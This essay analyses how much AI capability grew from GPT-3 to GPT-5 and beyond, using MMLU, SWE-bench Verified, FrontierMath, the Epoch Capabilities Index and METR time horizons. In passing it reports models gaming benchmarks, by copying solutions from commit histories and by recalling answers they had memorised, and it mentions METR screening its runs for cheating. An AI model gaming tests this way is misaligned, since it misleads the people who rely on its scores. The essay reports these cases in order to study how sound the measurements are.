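MMLU covers the whole period if o3 stands in for GPT-5. GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and o3 scored about 93%. Progress slowed sharply when measured in percentage points, from a gain of 42 to a gain of about 7. It slowed less when measured by error rate, which fell by three quarters and then by about half.

| Unit | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o3 | Ratio of the gains |
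|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 42 | 7 | 6 |
| Share of errors removed | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Log-odds | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-3 got 56 wrong, GPT-4 got 14 wrong and o3 got 7 wrong. So GPT-4 made a quarter as many errors as GPT-3, and o3 made half as many as GPT-4.

The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This ratio is 44/56, or 0.79, for GPT-3, 6.1 for GPT-4 and 13.3 for o3, which gives log-odds of −0.24, 1.82 and 2.59. The gains are the differences between these values. On this scale a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75 and a rise from 50% to 55% as only 0.20, which addresses Epoch's worry about raw points. The scale is natural if a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-shaped curve as its ability grows, a common assumption in the theory of testing.

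The gain from GPT-4 to o3 is smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in every row, but it is one sixth as large in one row and two thirds as large in another. The share of errors removed is the better unit for someone who has to find and correct a model's mistakes, while points are better for someone who wants to know how many more questions it can answer. o3 came 25 months after GPT-4, compared with 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the slowdown per month is milder in all three units.

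### Wrong answers in the answer key

These calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%. But some questions have the wrong answer in the key, and a model loses points on them when it answers correctly.

If 5% of MMLU's answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. GPT-3 would then have had 51 points left to gain, of which GPT-4 gained 42, or 82%. GPT-4 would have had 9 points left, of which o3 gained 7, or 78%. By this measure, progress barely slowed. The 5% is only an illustration, but MMLU does contain enough wrong keys to change how models rank, according to earlier work by Gema and colleagues cited in Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

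Land and Bikel examined 20,986 questions from seven other benchmarks. They compared the answers of 114 models and looked for questions on which better models were less likely to match the answer key. The key was wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, judging by reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the verdicts of several strong models. Some of the errors came from earlier datasets, whose questions the benchmarks' creators had copied without checking the answers.

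Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, reported much larger numbers. They asked each of six models every question 20 times and flagged questions on which the stronger models did worse than the weaker ones by more than chance would explain. They flagged 27% to 32% of MMLU and 48% to 58% of GPQA, depending on which six models they used.

A flagged question needs review, but most of the flagged GPQA questions probably have correct answer keys. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, the part of GPQA that companies usually report. That score would be nearly impossible if half the keys were wrong. Many of the models Hu and colleagues used were small, and on a hard question a model with some knowledge may choose a tempting wrong answer more often than one that guesses at random.

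### Tests that GPT-4 failed

Obsolete cites a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for GPT-5, which gives the opposite impression to MMLU. In log-odds, the gain is 4.2, twice GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 on MMLU.

But choosing a test because the older model failed it exaggerates progress. Models have uneven skills, so a search for GPT-4's failures finds its particular weaknesses and leaves out what it could already do, where GPT-5 could improve only a little. Ratios like the one in Doucet's market exaggerate progress further. If GPT-4 Turbo had solved only one of the 500 tasks, GPT-5's score would be 325 times as high instead of 23 times.

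The 2.8% may also reflect the scaffold as much as the model. On Princeton's HAL leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 29.8% when it ran as an agent, able to take many steps on each task. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but a tenfold difference between two models of the GPT-4 family is hard to attribute to better weights alone. Measured from 29.8%, GPT-5's gain shrinks to 35 points, which is still large.

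The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes very different kinds of software, from simple loops to systems that generate several solutions and then review them. Its maintainers added a separate ranking, Bash Only, in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold.

GPT-5's score also varies, but less. Epoch AI measured 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reported 74.9%. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. Epoch left out 16 that didn't run reliably on its computers, a practice that its *SWE-bench Verified* describes as fairly common. If OpenAI had counted its 23 missing tasks as failures, GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5%.

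### Contamination and tuning to the test

A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included its questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially at risk because the projects, problem reports and fixes are all public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem report for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identifier.

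OpenAI also had engineers check 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require. In one case, the tests called a new function by a name the task never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks can be solved only by luck or memory, a model that relies on neither can score at most about 84%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 97%. Assuming that Vals AI used the full set with its original tests, Claude Opus 5 must have passed most of the flawed tasks.

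GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Memory clearly plays a part, because in its written reasoning for one task the model recalled a later version of the software that contained a detail the task didn't mention. Some of the tasks may only have been unfair, and a strong model could guess what the tests required. Either way, the last dozen points on SWE-bench Verified are a poor measure of programming skill.

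OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of similar tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of that benchmark also, in which a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

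Some of these flaws raise scores. When the tests check too little, an incomplete fix can pass, and the engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A model can copy solutions this way even if it never saw them in training.

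Contamination can also hide progress. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the models had encountered some of those vulnerabilities before, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. On that version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, which widened the gap between them from 21.5 points to 33.5. The new tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop in scores.

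A benchmark can exaggerate progress even without leaked or memorised answers. Wildeford pointed out that tests favour well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. A company that trains its models on similar problems will raise their scores faster than their ability to handle vague and messy requests.

### The same model under different conditions

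Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a scaffold that preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% at a lower cost (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The weights were identical, yet the 37-point difference is nearly as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 on MMLU.

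Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI pooled many runs on its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and found that ChatGPT Agent, the only one of the systems that could search the web, had solved 14 problems that none of the others had (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI warned against comparing AIME scores achieved with tools to scores achieved without them.

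In its main results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but GPT-4 had no such setting, so the gap between their scores isn't due to better weights alone.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI created FrontierMath in November 2024 with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote unpublished problems so that models couldn't have seen them. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems. To write these, professors and postdoctoral researchers typically worked for weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

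When Tier 4 launched, the best model scored about 5%. Across all attempts, models had solved only three problems, and their solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but that the models hadn't properly justified. Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved for decades. Fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

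Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. His comparison is useful evidence because a checker that sees only the final answer can't distinguish a proof from a guess based on a pattern that happened to hold.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In November 2025 Epoch let models use ten times as many tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In June 2026 it released a second version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If models couldn't have earned credit for any of those 19 in their original form, the highest possible score on the first version was 62%.

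| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | First | 13% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First | 38% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | Second | 22% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Second | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second | 97.6% | OpenAI |

On the corrected problems, the score rose from 22% with GPT-5 to 97.6% with GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. OpenAI and Epoch may have used different scaffolds and amounts of computation, but these would have to differ enormously to account for a 76-point gain.

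With so few problems, small differences between top scores mean little. The official score uses 41 problems, since two of the 43 that remain are public, and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it got one wrong. One more correct answer would have given it 100%, where log-odds are infinite. Luck also matters at lower scores. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems on each of two runs, but only eight different problems across both (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

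OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro did not do better on them. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch had kept private (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. This makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the rise up to GPT-5.4, but doesn't rule it out in later models.

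Epoch's researchers have moved on to unsolved problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, a score of 3%, and the other four systems solved none. If its successor solves 20, the score will be ten times as high, largely because the starting score is so low. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified was 23 times GPT-4 Turbo's for much the same reason.

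## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale of capability?

MMLU is too easy to separate the best models of 2026, and FrontierMath would have been far too hard for GPT-3, so neither test can cover the whole period. But many models have taken several tests, and their results let us work out how much harder one test is than another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses these comparisons to put models from different years on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded.

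### How the index works

The mathematics comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who took different tests. You can't directly compare the marks of two pupils who sat different exams, but if enough other pupils sat both, you can estimate how much harder one exam was and adjust for it. Item response theory normally uses results on individual questions. For many benchmarks only the overall scores are available, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one question scored between 0% and 100%.

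Their formula for the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Statisticians call σ the link function because it links unobservable capability to observable scores.

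When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives a score of σ(0), or 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%. A benchmark with a slope of 2 covers the same range of scores over half the range of capability. It separates models of similar capability well, but is of little use for models far above or below its difficulty.

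In log-odds, the formula is linear: α_b(C_m − D_b). If a model's capability C_m rises by one unit, its log-odds on each benchmark rise by that benchmark's slope, α_b.

Epoch starts with only the scores. A program then searches simultaneously for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Two invented models and two invented benchmarks can show how this is possible.

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
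|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 95% | 88% |

In log-odds, A scored 1 on the easier benchmark and −2 on the harder one, while B scored 3 and 2. The formula multiplies the slope by the difference between capability and difficulty, so we can choose the scale's zero and unit. The simplest choice is to give the easier benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which makes A's capability 1 and B's 3. On the harder benchmark, B's two extra units of capability raise the log-odds by 4, so the slope is 2. The difficulty is also 2, since 2 × (1 − 2) gives A's −2 and 2 × (3 − 2) gives B's 2.

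Now suppose that a third model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 95%, which is 3 in log-odds. Solving 2 × (C − 2) = 3 gives it a capability of 3.5, from which we can predict that it would score 97% on the easier benchmark. We couldn't put the models on one scale if A had taken only the easier benchmark and B only the harder one, because B's 88% could then be due to either a strong model or a benchmark that was easier than we thought.

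With real data, no set of values reproduces every score exactly, so the program chooses the values that give the smallest total squared error. Ho and colleagues fitted 253 unknown values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces newer models to rank higher.

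The published index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. They include old, saturated ones such as MMLU because earlier models took those tests. Some scores come from the developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model's capability instead of a single best one. The fit includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end provide little information.

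### How Epoch chose the numbers on the scale

The zero and unit of the full index are also arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ho and colleagues had estimated raw capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 for these two models, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points. Their raw estimate of 2.51 for o3 converts to 130 + (2.51 − 1.81) × 20/0.84, or about 147.

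As with degrees Celsius, the scale's zero has no special meaning. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this doesn't make it 15% more capable, and Epoch AI could just as well have set the two models' scores to 0 and 1. Epoch does claim that differences between scores are meaningful. It says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Any comparison between the step to GPT-4 and the step to GPT-5 depends on that claim.

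### What the scores imply about GPT-4 and GPT-5

These scores come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June version) | June 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none, because Epoch fixed it |
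| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

On this scale, GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3. GPT-4.5 is almost exactly halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 came out ten months after GPT-5 and is 12 points above it, which is half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about a third of the time.

GPT-3 isn't in these data, which start in 2023. Ho and colleagues also tried a longer version that included earlier models, where GPT-3 had a raw capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. The step to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step to GPT-4, which is the opposite of what most people felt in August 2025. However, the "GPT-3" here is text-davinci-001, a later version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 of 2020 would probably have scored lower, making the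 step to GPT-4 larger. Ho and colleagues also warn that their estimates for early models rest on few scores and are especially unreliable.

In a second fit, which Epoch AI made with data up to December 2025, the two steps look much more alike. InstructGPT, another instruction-following version of GPT-3, scores 104.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, a step of 21 points, compared with 24 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But InstructGPT's interval runs from 80.0 to 111.7, so even if GPT-4's score were exact, the first step could be anywhere from 14 to 46 points. The index is good evidence that GPT-5 was a large step from GPT-4, but its estimate for GPT-3 is too uncertain to show which step was larger.

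Small gaps are unreliable for newer models too. Epoch gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 121.9, more than four points below the March version, although OpenAI had made only a minor update. Scores also shift as new results arrive, because Epoch refits everything together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December 2025 fit, but GPT-5.2 is very slightly ahead in the September 2026 data.

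Those data stop in mid-August, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. The software company MindStudio reported in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index, which would mean it scored above 162.5.

Guessing GPT-6 Astra's ECI from its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be risky. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the private Tier 4 problems implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. The estimate gets less precise as scores approach 100%. It can also be well off in the middle of the range. OpenAI's 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol implies an ECI of about 169 on the same curve, but Epoch's score for that model, which also draws on many other tests, is 161.1.

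### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI thinks that progress sped up and that reasoning models were responsible. It drew one straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that set records between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and another through the 13 reasoning models that set records between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The second also starts almost five points above the first in September 2024, so reasoning models seem to have brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth.

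In its analysis of the December 2025 data, Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for a single bend in the trend and picked the one that left the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The trend rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch checked whether the bend improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, that penalise a formula for each additional number it has to fit. The line with the bend scored better than the straight line on both. When Epoch repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the record-setting models, the line with the bend scored better about 90% of the time by AIC and 80% by BIC.

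However, the 90% interval for this date ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September. The method may explain the mismatch. It required the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September could only appear as a bend that began months earlier. Fitting separate lines to the two kinds of model avoids this problem.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test of eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then repeated this with one more data point each time. A curve that only fits past data well does badly on this test. The separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on three measures: the ECI, METR's measure of task length, and an index that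 Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise rate of progress.

On a fourth measure, based on the WeirdML set of machine-learning problems, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch suggested that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

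The three measures that accelerated are not independent. The ECI includes the mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's measure as part of it too. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

Ho and colleagues found a similar bend with their own method. The rate rose 1.95-fold, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Their bend is weak evidence on its own, because the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none. A straight line through the records up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, which is better evidence of an acceleration.

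Epoch's scores also suggest that reasoning models don't account for the whole change. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year. Over the next eight months, to GPT-4.5, it rose by 7.6 points, or about 11 a year. I would not rely on the exact figures, since GPT-4's score is uncertain and it's easy to find a contrast by choosing the dividing point afterwards. But the record seems to have started rising faster in mid-2024 even among models that didn't reason at length. Changes in how companies trained the models, or in the tests, may explain this.

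### Does every point stand for the same amount of progress?

The most serious objection to the ECI is that nobody has shown it to be an interval scale, one on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. Unless it is one, a higher score can indicate that one model is more capable than another, but not how much more capable.

The size of the scale's steps depends on the logistic function, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Under this function, a rise from 27% to 50% equals a rise from 73% to 88%, since each is one unit of log-odds. Another function would space these scores differently. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well.

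For the invented models, the choice between the logistic function and the straight line greatly changes the relative size of the steps, but not the order of the models. With the logistic function, their capabilities were 1, 3 and 3.5, so the step from B to the third model was a quarter of the step from A to B. With the straight line, it is less than a tenth for the same test scores.

Real data limit this distortion, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another. Switching to the straight line would probably change individual scores but not the broad picture. But this assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness, and there's no obvious reason why a coding test and a science quiz should share one. If each benchmark can have its own curve, you can stretch any part of the capability scale, bend the curves to compensate,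 and predict the same benchmark scores. The same results would then be compatible with steady progress, a slowdown or an acceleration.

The shared curve predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. This fit is a good reason to trust the index's general ordering of models, but it can't confirm that steps on the index are equal, since other curves could predict the scores just as well.

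Benchmarks also change with the models, because people write new tests to distinguish between current models. Many tests from 2024 onwards involve long problems in mathematics and programming, which suit reasoning models. Their slopes are about one and a half times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, so their scores respond more sharply to a given gain in capability.

In principle the formula allows for this, because it gives each benchmark its own slope. But Ho and colleagues' program penalises large values to keep estimates stable when data are sparse, a common technique which could make it underestimate the steepest slopes. Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 3 but the program estimates it as 2. A model that gains one unit of capability gains three units of log-odds, which the program converts to 1.5 units of capability, so progress appears 50% faster than it was.

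This could explain part of the apparent acceleration, which shows up in the mathematics index, where a benchmark from 2021 is joined to newer ones, but not in WeirdML, which is a single benchmark throughout. It would also explain why models without reasoning seemed to improve faster from mid-2024.

Steeper tests are a weaker explanation for the gap between models released at the same time. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model without reasoning, scored 135.2. Even if steeper tests had exaggerated that gap by half, the true gap would be five points, which is most of a year's progress at the earlier rate. Reasoning models were therefore a large improvement, at least on the kinds of task in the index.

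Epoch accepts part of the objection, saying that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI and that the absolute slope of a trend means nothing. But it maintains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress, which is true only if the steps on the scale are equal or nearly equal.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their results depend on particular benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the overall rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units a year in 95% of cases, close to the original 0.55. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks that the companies ignore. Models scored only about three ECI points higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be chance, so training for the test doesn't seem to explain most of the rise. Neither check directly addresses the bend in 2024, but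 one could refit the index using only benchmarks from before the first reasoning models and see whether the bend remains.

Some comparisons depend only on the order of the models. GPT-5 is further from GPT-4 than from o3 on any scale that keeps the three in order, because o3 lies between the other two. But the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 don't overlap, so stretching one part of the scale can make either step the larger. The ECI gives a reasonable estimate of their relative size if the logistic function is right, but we can't determine whether it is from the scores alone.

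### More than one kind of ability

A single number also leaves out differences between models with similar overall scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They cite Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics.

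Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

Comparing people with models shows the limits of a single scale most clearly, because no one ranking of tests by difficulty fits both. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

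A Bayesian version of the index from August 2026 estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. The formula weights each ability according to the benchmark, adds the results and compares the total with the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. It placed the best models above every human group in science but below human experts on abstract puzzles. It predates GPT-6 Astra.

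Estimating four abilities takes more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The results became more stable with two added assumptions, that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on practical tasks. This version is also a poor test of whether successive generations improve, because it already assumes they probably do.

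Kearns (2025) raised a more basic doubt in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, about whether a combined scale measures ability or mostly model size. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to measure. Kearns applied the standard methods from psychology to results from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor that looked like general ability but mostly reflected model size. Those methods were designed for people, who have no equivalent of model size. Kearns proposed a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which then influence the scores, with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, it fit the results better than the standard methods did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on scaling laws.

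If the ECI had the same problem, a high score might mean little more than that a company had trained a large model. That seems unlikely for recent models, since GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and the smaller o3-mini scored 141.5. The index reflects something besides size, but it's harder to tell how much of that is general capability and how much is skill at problems whose answers are easy to check.

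## What does the length of task a model can finish tell us?

METR, the nonprofit whose measurements forecasters used to judge GPT-5, describes a model's ability by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the model can finish. Time is a more familiar unit than an ECI score, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index. METR's scale also covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which hardly any single benchmark does.

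### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of 66 new, shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also by METR, explains that METR looked at length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but failed to string many steps together.

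METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals to do it as quickly as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

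METR then runs the model in a scaffold, six times on each task, and checks for runs in which it cheated. To these results it fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function from the ECI. The model's chance of success on a task of length h is σ(0), or 50%, so h is its 50% time horizon. The formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores.

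In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve relating its chance of success to task length. Each doubling of length multiplies its odds of success by about 0.57, so its chance falls to 36% for tasks of four and a half hours and 24% for tasks of nine.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person. The contractors also start without knowing the code, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project. Tasks near the horizon vary in how reliably a model completes them. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,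 and had mixed results on the rest.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 80% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, tasks of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | not measured |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | about 1 minute | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |

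Epoch AI calculates that the 50% horizon grew 36-fold (5.2 doublings) from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold (4.6 doublings) from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Rounding GPT-4's horizon to five minutes gives Obsolete's figures of 33 and 27. The first step took 1,020 days and the second 877, so the horizon grew at nearly the same rate in both, doubling about every 197 days before GPT-4 and every 189 days after it.

The rises in the 80% horizon are similar, at about 30-fold and 25-fold. GPT-5 was a much smaller step up from the best models of summer 2025. The previous records were 1 hour 50 minutes at 50%, set by xAI's Grok 4, and 20 minutes at 80%, set by o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 beat both records by about a quarter.

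METR revised its tasks in January 2026, which changed the comparison between the two steps a lot. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and openings for cheating. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the ratio between them went from 25 to 61. The new ratio means that the horizon doubled every 148 days on average from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

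METR didn't run GPT-3 on the new tasks, partly because the scaffold would have needed major changes. It keeps the old estimate of 9 seconds for GPT-3 when it draws the trend from 2019. With that estimate, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to 23-fold, or a doubling every 225 days. The step to GPT-4 was somewhat larger on the old tasks, and the step to GPT-5 is much larger on the new ones.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no strict rule for selecting them, so neither set is obviously the right one. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new tasks is about two to eight hours, and the one for GPT-4 is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes.

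These ratios can also mislead because METR's formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for models with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a three-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

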